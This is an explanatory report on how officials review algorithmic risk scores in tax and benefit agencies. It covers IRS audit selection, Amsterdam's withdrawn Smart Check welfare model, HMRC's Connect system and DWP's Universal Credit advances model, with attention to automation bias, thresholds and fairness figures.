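# Human Review of Government Risk Rankings in Tax and Benefit Agencies

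## How a risk score becomes a case on an official's desk

Tax and benefit agencies receive far more returns and claims than their staff can check, so many use statistical models to estimate, from past cases, how likely each new case is to be fraudulent, wrong or otherwise non-compliant. The agency ranks cases by this estimate, called a risk score, and officials examine the ones near the top. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used models to help select audits since the 1970s (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, 2022).

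Agencies usually say that the model only flags cases and that a member of staff makes the final decision. How much this assurance means depends on whether the official judges the case herself or mostly approves the score. To tell which, one has to know what she receives, in what order, and what she has to decide about it.

### From a claim to a recorded outcome

A grandmother raising her grandson might claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-paid workers. The IRS pays out any amount of the credit that exceeds the tax they owe, so she is in effect claiming a benefit on a tax return. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in detail what happens next.

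A system called the Dependent Database first compares her return with outside records, among them a registry of child support and custody orders and a Social Security file. That file links children only to their birth parents, so it cannot directly confirm that the boy is her grandson. Rules in the system then flag returns that conflict with the records or look odd in some other way.

The IRS then scores the flagged returns. Until 2024 it used a model built from the results of past audits, with 44 rules for predicting that an audit would change the return. Each rule had a confidence value, and a return's score depended on how many rules it triggered and the total of their confidence values. GAO noticed that a return could trigger all the same rules as another return, plus others, and still get a lower score. A newer machine-learning model has since replaced this model.

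The IRS division in charge sets the number of audits for the month before it selects any returns. It then ranks the returns by score and selects from the highest down until it reaches that number. A return that ranks high enough becomes a referral, a case sent to a staff member because of its score or some other control. The taxpayer gets a letter asking for proof, and in most such audits the IRS also freezes the credit part of the refund until the audit ends. An examiner reads what the taxpayer sends back, and the IRS records the outcome as "change" or "no change".

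A recorded "change" to a tax return doesn't always mean that an examiner found an error. If a taxpayer never answers the audit letter, perhaps because she has moved, the IRS automatically changes the return, withholds the refund and records the same result. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by the Dependent Database ended in non-response. IRS officials conceded to GAO that some of those people were probably eligible, though they cited earlier research that did not point to a large number. The agency uses past results to plan future audits, so unanswered letters can make similar returns look like good targets. In its pilot, the newer model produced a lower no-change rate, but a high share of the audits it selected ended with no reply or an inadequate one.

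### What the official decides

"A member of staff makes the decision" can refer to three decisions: whether to look at the case, what to conclude about it, and what to do to the person. In the grandmother's audit, software selected the case. If she replies, an examiner decides whether her claim is right, but the freeze on her money began before any examiner had formed a view. The Dependent Database selected 264,577 of the 326,850 audits that the division ran in fiscal year 2022. Staff selected 4,260, a little over one percent, by going through returns themselves.

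Audits of small businesses and the self-employed work differently. Under the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), part of the agency's staff manual, an official called a classifier reviews scored returns, starting with the highest score. The classifier decides whether a return merits an audit, which items to question and who should do the work. A different employee must then carry out the audit. An official can therefore decide against an audit, despite a high score, before the taxpayer hears anything. However, the IRS also tells its offices to replace the human classifier with an automated tool "when appropriate".

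Under the IRS's *Revenue Protection Screening Procedures for Individual Master File Returns* (2026), filters and models select suspicious returns, and staff screen them before the IRS pays the refunds. Screeners send each return to an identity-theft programme, to income verification, to one of a few other destinations, or back to the files as "verified good", without deciding what the taxpayer owes.

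People say a system has a human in the loop when its output takes effect only through a person's decision. By that standard, a classified business audit has a human in the loop at selection and the grandmother's audit does not, even if an examiner eventually decides both. The difference matters to her because low-income families often depend on refunds for rent or car repairs, and even if an examiner rightly clears her in the end, she has gone without the money in the meantime.

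A risk score is also only one way a case reaches an official. In *IRS Return Selection* (2015), GAO counted more than 30 methods, drawing on seven sources, that the IRS's small-business division used to identify and review returns for possible audit. From here on, "reviewer" means any official who examines a referred case and either decides it or decides whether to investigate it.

### How agencies order the queue

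A threshold is the score above which the agency sends a case for review. One might expect an agency to set it by asking how much suspicion justifies a check. Often the number of available staff settles it instead. In the IRS's *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023) there is a worked example in which the agency needs 1,000 returns of one type. The top two bands of scores hold 817 returns and the top three hold 1,644, so it takes three bands, which puts the cutoff at 735. Had it needed only 800, two bands would have been enough and the cutoff would have been 759. A taxpayer with a score of 740 is therefore worth a look or not depending on staffing, with nothing on her return any different. (The IRS does weigh one statistical consideration too: its scores predict less well further down the list.)

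The simplest rule is to select cases by score alone. Moon and Guha (2026) explain in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when scarce public services such as housing are allocated this way, everyone ranked above the cutoff gets the service and no one below it does. Audit selection works the same way, except that people want to avoid being selected. Moon and Guha also show that when capacity is small, a slight change in budget can sharply alter how many times likelier one group is than another to be selected, while the gap in percentage points barely changes.

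An agency can also weight the score by the money at stake. Suppose one return has a 90 percent chance of being wrong by $300, and another has a 30 percent chance of being wrong by $5,000. The expected errors are $270 and $1,500, so the agency would rank the second return higher even though the first is more likely to be wrong.

Black and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using about 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had audited as a random sample. They trained models on part of the data and simulated audits of the top-ranked 0.644 percent of taxpayers, which scales up to about 1.1 million audits a year. Both rows below come from random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

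| Ranking by | Tax found | Audits with no change | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error above $200 | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected size of the error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Ranking by expected size found more than three times as much tax as ranking by probability, but it also selected far more people who owed little or nothing extra. The probability ranking selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers, while the expected-size ranking leaned heavily towards high earners. When Black and colleagues ranked by return per dollar of audit cost instead, audits fell almost entirely on people with low incomes. Audits of the top tenth of earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by post. Auditing poorer taxpayers is cheap partly because the IRS chose to do it by letter and to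 treat silence as non-compliance.

The meaning of a high place in the queue therefore depends on the ranking that produced it. A reviewer who took it as proof of an error would be wrong about roughly one taxpayer in thirty under the first ranking and nearly one in four under the second.

Deadlines also reorder the queue. The IRS generally assigns returns to examiners only if at least 18 months remain before its legal time limit runs out. Refund screening has a much shorter deadline. Once a refund has gone out, or staff can no longer stop it, the IRS has the screener refile the return. The status code "Return Sent to Refile" covers both returns that a screener verified as good and returns that staff reached too late. Treating every return with that code as a disagreement with the model would therefore overstate how often reviewers disagree with it.

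Quotas also affect which returns reach an examiner. The IRS plans a mix of return types, so an office that needs ten returns may order five of one type and five of another, even if the ten highest scores all belong to one type. The IRS also limits how much of a year's order of individual returns can arrive in a single quarter, so that people with similar scores face similar odds whenever they file. If an office has more returns than it needs, managers can close the surplus without examination.

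### A worked example with 10,000 claims

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The base rate (the share of all claims that are false) is therefore 2 percent. Staff can review 500 claims, so the agency refers the 500 with the highest scores, and 100 of those turn out to be false.

| | Referred | Not referred | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 100 | 200 |
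| Legitimate | 400 | 9,400 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of referred cases that are false, which here is 100 out of 500, or 20 percent. If the agency had picked 500 claims at random, it would have found about 10 false ones, so the model finds about ten times as many as chance would. But four in five of the people it referred did nothing wrong. Both figures are correct, and an agency defending its model will cite the first while a claimant's lawyer will cite the second. Legitimate claims outnumber false ones 49 to 1 here, so referring just 4 percent of the honest claimants is enough to make them the large majority of referrals.

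(Real precision can be much higher. In the simulated audits above it was 96.5 percent under the probability ranking, with so few audits available that the model could skim off the surest cases.)

Of the 500 claims in the queue, 400 are legitimate. A reviewer can correct all of these false positives, but doing so takes work, and her overall accuracy rate will not show whether she did it. She would be right 80 percent of the time if she approved all 500 claims without opening a file. Rejecting them all would stop 100 false claims but also deny 400 people with legitimate ones.

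She can do nothing about the 100 false claims that the model did not refer, because these false negatives never reach her desk. Even a perfect reviewer in this agency would stop only half of the false claims, because the ranking and the staffing determine which claims are reviewed. The agency can calculate a precision of 20 percent from the 500 reviewed cases, but it cannot use them to calculate the base rate or the number of false claims that got through.

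The only remedy is to review some cases that the model passed over. If the agency drew 100 at random from the 9,500, it would expect to find about one false claim, so a manager with a backlog might not bother. The IRS does pay for something like this. Its National Research Program picks returns by statistical sample rather than by risk, and Black and colleagues trained their models on that data because audits chosen for high risk do not represent taxpayers in general. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of IRS audit selection, found that models trained on both kinds of audit chose better than models trained on random audits alone, but warned that the mixture could worsen biases without careful correction. An agency can go further and mix randomly chosen control cases into the reviewers' queue, as Britain's welfare department did with its model for Universal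 Credit advances.

### Relying on a score too much, too little or selectively

A reviewer overrides the model when her decision differs from what the score or recommendation indicates. Researchers studied the mistakes people make with automated aids, mostly in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, long before benefit agencies adopted risk scores.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, trace the idea to studies in aviation and healthcare, and also apply the term to people who don't properly look for that information. In one example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground (Lee and See, 2004, *Trust in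 Automation*).

Selective adherence means following automated advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based the idea on studies of motivated reasoning, which had found that officials give more weight to information that agrees with what they already think. A reviewer might accept a high risk score for a claimant from a minority she distrusts but question the same score for someone else.

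Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. An earlier concept in automation research is "disuse", which Parasuraman and Riley discussed alongside "misuse", their word for over-reliance. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, noted that people are prone to both disuse and misuse. In the 10,000-claim agency, a reviewer who approves every referred claim because the computer is usually wrong ignores that a referred claim is ten times more likely than average to be false.

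Counting overrides cannot distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who clears cases at random, because in that agency both could clear 400 of their 500 cases. Telling them apart requires tests of independence. GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, an early review of the IRS's scoring system, already called for measuring how much influence the human classifiers had.

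## What agencies show their staff

An official who opens a referred case may see a risk score, the case's place in a ranking, a label such as "high risk", a set of reasons, or only the file. What she sees affects how easily she can disagree with the model. If she sees only a score of 0.8, she has nothing to check. If she also learns that the score is high because the claimant has three addresses on record, she can check whether two of them are out of date. An official who sees only the file has to start with the evidence, though she may well guess that something flagged the case.

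Most of what outsiders know about these displays comes from the agencies themselves, through public registers of algorithms, annual reports and staff manuals. These documents describe intended practice better than actual practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested how much one Dutch city's register reveals, using the entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to a claimant's details. Caseworkers consult Avola before making their own decision. The entry covered the data, the legal articles and the caseworkers' discretion. But when the researchers worked through the system with eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups, they identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including that claimants might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

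### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city put it on the national register and gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and aggregate results. The city began designing it in 2019, after the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

At the time, a caseworker read every new welfare application and could send suspicious ones to the city's investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a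 model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would handle fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that, roughly speaking, adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see which features raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

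Suppose an applicant scores 0.60. Under the procedure in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, Smart Check labels her application "investigation-worthy" and it goes to the city's enforcement department. An employee there checks whether it deserves an investigation. If he thinks not, he passes it to the income support department, which processes it like any other. If he agrees, a different enforcement employee investigates and writes advice, and an employee in income support then decides whether to grant the benefit. Colleagues in that department review each other's decisions.

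An applicant who scores 0.50 goes straight to income support, but staff there can still refer her to enforcement if something looks wrong. Staff can therefore act on a case the model did not flag, which they cannot do in an agency that shows them only the referred cases.

The city designed Smart Check to show staff both the label and the data that had led to it. It also documented all the data the model used, wrote work instructions to counter automation bias, and trained employees to use the model's output.

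This is a careful design, and the first screener could stop a case before anyone asked for bank statements. But applications that scored 0.57 and 0.95 carried the same label, and the register entry does not make clear whether the screener also saw the score or had to write down his reasons for dropping a case. If he had to justify dropping a case but not passing it on, agreeing with the model would have been quicker, which matters in a busy office.

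Splitting the work among three people also protects the applicant less than it seems to. The investigator knows that both the model and a colleague picked out the application, but the colleague's choice adds little independent evidence if he mostly follows the model's labels instead of judging applications himself.

The IRS fixes the number of audits in advance, whereas Amsterdam set a threshold score for Smart Check and sent everyone above it to enforcement, however many there were. A threshold set too low would therefore lead to too many investigations.

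### The pilot and its withdrawal

Before using Smart Check on live claims, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

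The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies seldom do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias ran opposite to the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. This difference could have helped, because a reviewer who judges cases independently can catch some of the mistakes that a model makes and she doesn't. If she defers to the model, applicants face its bias instead of the caseworkers'.

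But a reviewer could hardly have noticed the model's bias from her own queue. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating whom it flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

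A screener sees only flagged applications, so her experience would match the middle row. If she noticed any difference, the label would have seemed a little more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. The bottom row shows how likely a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her application was to be flagged, and calculating that requires information about the applicants the model did not flag.

The city chose to even out another measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was 13.7 percent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 percent for the others. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and that no group should bear more of that harm than another. To reduce the gap, it reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western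 one. It did the reverse among the rest. The gap almost disappeared, but full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, did worse after the change. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop the project, arguing that such a tool was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model.

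Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was no better than a caseworker at identifying the applications that deserved one. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports blamed a low threshold for the extra investigations. More than half of the applications in the training data were investigation-worthy, but the old process had flagged only about 7 percent of people, so a model trained on that data greatly overestimated how many applications needed investigation. A higher threshold would easily have fixed this, but it would not have explained the new bias, and some of the team wanted another year to work on the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped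 the pilot. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had already found to be biased.

The pilot measured how well the model chose, but it provides little evidence of whether the staff who checked the labels deferred to the model. To learn that, the city would have needed to find out how the same staff judged the same applications without the labels.

The published accounts disagree about whether anything like this happened. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The human review in the Pulitzer Center's account may be the enforcement employee's check, which came after the label. That would fit the register entry, and it would mean that the employee already knew the model's label and the reasons for it.

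The pilot's accuracy figures have a related weakness. A flag counted as correct if city staff agreed that the application deserved investigation, a judgement the city admitted was open to interpretation. Staff who deferred to the model would have made it look accurate. It looked mediocre, so staff must have disagreed with a fair number of its labels at some stage, which is some evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping. But if they disagreed only after an investigator had gone through the applicant's bank statements, the first screener had given her little protection.

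### Two other Dutch arrangements

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked people already receiving welfare and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a project built on the city's model. Someone always ranks highest, even in a year when everyone is honest, so a high rank is weaker evidence than it may seem to the official who receives it.

The inputs were also a problem. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the Rotterdam algorithm ranked people partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Somebody at the city must have recorded how recipients dressed. An official who later took a high score as an independent reason for suspicion might have been relying on a colleague's earlier impression.

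Amsterdam still uses a far simpler tool for self-employed people who apply for the benefit known as Bbz. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Application form Bbz* entry, a decision tree uses the applicant's answers to either award the benefit automatically or pass the application to an employee, who handles it by hand. The software cannot refuse a claim. An employee who receives an application knows that it was not simple enough for the form to approve. That is a much weaker hint than "investigation-worthy", and she would have little reason to treat it as a finding against the applicant.

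### Connect and the British tax investigator

Tax agencies tend to publish less than Amsterdam did. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has used a system called Connect since 2010 to compare taxpayers' declarations with other records about them. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Artificial intelligence in automated decision making in tax administration* (2024) notes that HMRC has published little about how it uses the system.

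The available accounts describe pictures of linked records rather than risk scores. Taxation, a trade magazine, explained that Connect has two parts. A small number of specialist analysts use one to profile data, for instance by matching tax credit claims against other records to find undeclared partners. The other, the Integrated Compliance Environment (ICE), draws the links between records. An official might see a person joined by lines to a company, a trust, a bank account and an expensive car.

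Many caseworkers do not operate ICE themselves. In HMRC's *Labour Provider Guidance*, an internal manual, the agency tells them to send a request form to a colleague who has access. It also recommends that they talk the search through with this colleague, and perhaps sit beside him while he runs it, so that the report does not fill up with irrelevant data. (HMRC withheld part of the manual's page on Connect under freedom of information exemptions.)

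A caseworker who requests a report like this is less passive than one who receives a score, because she decides what to ask. She can also inspect each link, but it is easy to read too much into one. Two company directors at the same address may be running a fraud together, or they may rent offices in the same building. And because she chose the search, she may find mostly what she already suspected. She is then more at risk of confirming her own suspicions than of deferring to a machine.

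Staff also use ICE only after someone has taken an interest in a taxpayer, often because software flagged that taxpayer. HMRC wrote in its annual report for 2025–26 that it uses AI and advanced analytics to highlight returns that may contain inaccuracies, and that this is one of the main ways it finds cases to investigate. The minister James Murray told MPs, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025), that HMRC uses predictive analytics to identify the taxpayers most likely to be non-compliant, and that all its tools keep a "human in the loop".

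IFA's *HMRC Connect* (2025) quotes an HMRC spokesperson as saying that Connect is "not the sole deciding factor" in starting or steering an investigation, and that human insight also counts. That could be true even if Connect settled nearly every case, and the article describes how staff take part as unclear. It also quotes a 2020 government document that lists building "case packages" for teams of investigators among HMRC's uses of AI. An investigator who receives a package assembled around a suspected risk starts from that suspicion, even if the package shows no risk score.

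Tax law gives an HMRC officer the formal power to disagree with a risk ranking. The Institute for Fiscal Studies lists opening an enquiry into a personal tax return among the decisions that call for an officer's discretion. To end an enquiry, the officer must issue a closure notice stating her opinion on whether the return needs amending. The notice records her conclusion about the return, so it would not show whether she had questioned whatever led her to open the enquiry.

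Totals do not help much either. HMRC says AI and advanced analytics helped protect and recover £10 billion in tax in 2025–26, but that figure covers software and staff together. *Connect boosts HMRC compliance yield* (2025), by the accountancy firm GHLD, reports that 4,300 staff can use Connect and that it enabled 540,000 compliance cases in 2024–25, a year in which HMRC carried out only about 316,000 compliance checks. The two figures may count different things. Another firm, Azets, suggests in *£4.6bn recovered by HMRC through data analytics tool ‘Connect’* that the larger one may include "nudge letters", which prompt people to look again at their tax affairs. If so, many of these cases may have involved no official's judgement about the individual taxpayer.

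A recent mistake over Child Benefit shows that a decision can depend on a single item in the file. HMRC used Home Office flight data to find parents who had lost their entitlement by moving abroad. The scheme matched data without ranking cases. According to a letter from HMRC's chief executive that the Treasury Committee (2025) published, a pilot in 2024 prevented £17 million in incorrect payments. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped a check on whether the parent was employed. It has since acknowledged service failures and restored the check. On its own, a flight record can make a family that took a long holiday look like one that emigrated. Most officials would think again if they saw evidence that the parent had a current job in Britain.

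The IRS classifiers who screen small-business returns have a clearer task than the one HMRC's published material describes for its officers. But they know how the returns ranked before they begin, because the pile is in score order.

### Denmark's scores

Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits agency, uses models to flag people for fraud investigation. Amnesty International studied them between 2022 and 2024 and described its methods in GIJN's *How We Did It*, published by a network of investigative journalists. (The Danish authorities dispute parts of its findings.)

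One of the models, Really Single, tries to predict whether pensioners and parents who receive extra money for living alone really do live alone. Another, Model Abroad, scores a person's "foreign affiliation" from their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty obtained a chart of each input's weight in Really Single. Some of the most heavily weighted inputs are themselves scores, such as a "housing score" and a measure of how "atypical" a person's living arrangements are.

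This matters for any agency that wants to help its reviewers by giving them reasons. Several of Smart Check's features were facts that a screener could look up, such as the number of addresses on file. But if a Danish caseworker learned that a pensioner was ranked high risk because of a high "atypical resident" score, the reason would itself be an unexplained number. The pensioner might have a secret partner, or she might be a grandmother who lives with her son's family. Amnesty worried about households like the grandmother's, which are common among migrants.

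The agency also told Amnesty that it consistently overwrites its information on high-risk cases and keeps no history. Unless someone saved the classifications elsewhere, nobody can work out how often caseworkers disagreed with the model by clearing people it had flagged, or whether they cleared people with foreign ties less often than others.

Amnesty asked for a joint audit with access to code and data. The agency refused because the data were sensitive and details of the models might help fraudsters. Both concerns are reasonable, though Amsterdam avoided sharing sensitive data by running the journalists' tests itself and giving them only the totals. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and Rotterdam said that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

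### When software also writes the summary

In all these arrangements, a reviewer who distrusts the model can read the file. This is a weaker safeguard if software has also condensed the file.

In its 2025–26 report, HMRC described trialling and beginning to adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so that caseworkers can summarise information faster. It is also designing tools that will summarise cases quickly and let caseworkers query large sets of documents. Wall (2026), in *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK*, an article on Microsoft's website, reports that Copilot is going to 28,000 staff at first and perhaps to 50,000 later. In the article, Dave Johnson, a senior HMRC official, says that generative AI can summarise the vast amounts of data that complex cases can involve, and that a human with the relevant tax expertise will review and sign off any decision.

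Agencies use summaries because officials can't read thousands of pages closely in every case. A summary can miss things, but so can a tired official skimming a box of invoices, and a good summary might free her to think harder about the parts that matter. It is unclear, though, whether an official who signs off after reading a summary has reviewed the case or only the summary.

Fiona Fernie, a tax investigations partner at an accountancy firm, told IFA's reporters that somebody who declares £25,000 of income but pays £75,000 into the bank, for example, might trigger an enquiry. Suppose that analytics flag this return, and the trader replies with forty pages of documents, including a letter on page 31 showing that £50,000 of the money was an inheritance. If the officer's summary describes the mismatch but omits the letter, she could verify every sentence against the bank records and still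 reach the wrong conclusion. An omission is harder for her to catch than a false statement, because she can find it only by reading the documents themselves.

This may not count as automation bias, which requires that the officer had better information available. The letter is available only in that it is somewhere in the file. Whether the officer should have found it depends on how much time her managers gave her, and an agency that introduces summaries to save time will be tempted to give her less.

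The trader might complain, but Wall reports that HMRC is also developing an AI agent to summarise complaints for the staff who handle them. If that summary also omits the letter, the one document that mattered, a second official will review the case without seeing it.

It is hard to tell how far such tools have spread. In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive told MPs that the department was testing automatic summaries of telephone calls, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC perm sec says AI adoption won’t reduce staff numbers*. HMRC has been less open about any use of language models on claims for research and development tax relief. When Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business that deals with such claims, asked whether it held information on this, HMRC refused to confirm or deny it. He appealed and won a ruling that ordered HMRC to hand the information over, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI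 freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*.

Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that shows officers simplified views of complex visa applications to speed up their decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports immigration lawyers' complaints that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version without reading the full application. The lawyers pointed to refusals in standard wording that seemed to have little to do with the evidence applicants had sent. The department says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. That may well be true, but the lawyers were worried about what officers had read, and a spreadsheet can leave out as much of an application as a language model's summary can.

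Canada also uses a separate system to sort visitor visa applications by risk. One tool may therefore have set an application's priority, and another condensed its contents, before an officer sees it. The officer has the legal authority to make the final decision, but she may be basing it on a page of extracts.

The table compares what officials work from under several of these designs.

| Tool | What the official works from | What she can decide |
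|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam (withdrawn in 2023) | A label, with the data that led to it | Whether to investigate; other staff investigate and decide the claim |
| Bbz form, Amsterdam | An application that the form did not approve automatically | Whether to award the benefit |
| Avola, a Dutch city | The result of applying the written benefit rules | Whether the claimant is eligible |
| Connect, HMRC | A picture of linked records, sometimes requested through a colleague | Whether to open an enquiry, and what to conclude |
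| IRS small-business classification | Scored returns, highest first | Whether to audit, and which items to question |
| Chinook, Canada (immigration) | A condensed view of the application | Whether to grant the visa |

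## The British Universal Credit Advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with little or no income. The first payment can take up to six weeks to arrive, so claimants who can't cover their rent in the meantime can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the estimated amount of that first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recovers the money in instalments from their later payments. In 2024–25 it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, an average of roughly £570 each.

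The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests for Universal Credit advances for staff to check before it pays. DWP does not tell reviewers a request's risk rating or that a model sent it to them, whereas Amsterdam's Smart Check gave the screener a label and the data behind it. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk. It has published some results by age and nationality, which give outsiders a rare chance to check whether reviewers in a benefits agency simply go along with a model.

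### From request to decision

Advances attracted fraud soon after the department let people apply for them online. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate by the National Audit Office, which audits government departments. The estimate was 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. For a time, the department required claimants to attend an appointment so staff could check their circumstances before paying, but in-person checks stopped during the pandemic. The model went live in May 2022, as revealed by one of 51 freedom of information requests to the department that Currie and Spring (2025) analysed in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*.

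The department describes the process in a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and in a register entry with the same title. When a claimant requests an advance, the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model, a supervised classifier that the department trained on past requests with known outcomes. The model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high enough, the request goes immediately to an employee, who reviews the available information, asks for more if necessary, and approves or declines the request. If neither the model nor another fraud control flags a request, the department approves it automatically.

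The model therefore cannot refuse anyone by itself. If a reviewer refuses a claimant an advance, she can ask again, and the department decides her underlying Universal Credit claim separately. She can also appeal in the ordinary way. But she may never learn that a model flagged her, and the reviewer can't tell her because he doesn't know.

DWP argues that a referral does little harm to honest claimants. The median delay was zero days for requests that no control picked out, and one day for those that the model flagged and a reviewer then approved. But a median doesn't show how long the longest waits were. If reviewers cleared six requests in ten by the next day and the other four took a fortnight, the median could still be one day. People ask for advances because they are short of money, so a fortnight's wait could be serious.

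### What reviewers do not know

Reviewers can't defer to a score they never see, but they can still guess at it. The department approves unsuspicious requests automatically, so receiving a request gives a reviewer some reason to think something about it is odd. This is weaker evidence than Smart Check's label, because other fraud controls also send requests to staff and some of the requests are control cases.

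The department says that control cases, a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, guard against confirmation bias (the tendency to find what one expects to find) and help it monitor false negatives. A control case can reveal a false negative even if the reviewer doesn't know that controls exist. But controls are more likely to make a reviewer less suspicious of everything in her queue if she knows about them, or if they are common enough for her to notice how many ordinary requests she sees.

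Currie and Spring report that the department sends these cases without the caseworkers' knowledge. This may mean only that caseworkers can't tell which requests are controls. If they don't know that controls exist, and only one request in two hundred is a control, the controls will do very little to change how they think. The department has not published the actual proportion.

Hiding the score also means that reviewers may miss problems. Unlike Smart Check's screeners, DWP's reviewer isn't given reasons she can check, so she has to work out for herself what might be wrong. This is one reason researchers have run experiments on hiding scores.

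### Referrals and refusals in 2024–25

The fairness assessment covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, with at most one per claimant. For each group, the department calculated how likely the model was to refer a request, and how likely a reviewer was to refuse a referred request, relative to a comparison group. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
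|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(The figure of 49.24 is startling, but people aged 66 and over made only 0.1 percent of the requests. They can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a partner.)

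If reviewers had refused every request the model flagged, every figure in the last column would be 1. The department has published no refusal rate for any group, but its ratios limit what the rates could have been. The refusal rate for people aged 25 to 34 can't have exceeded 100 percent, and it was 1.22 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, so the rate for those aged 35 to 44 was at most 82 percent. The rate for people aged 55 to 65 was 0.58 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, or at most 48 percent, so reviewers approved more than half of the oldest group's flagged requests. By the same reasoning, they approved at least about three-quarters of those from couples.

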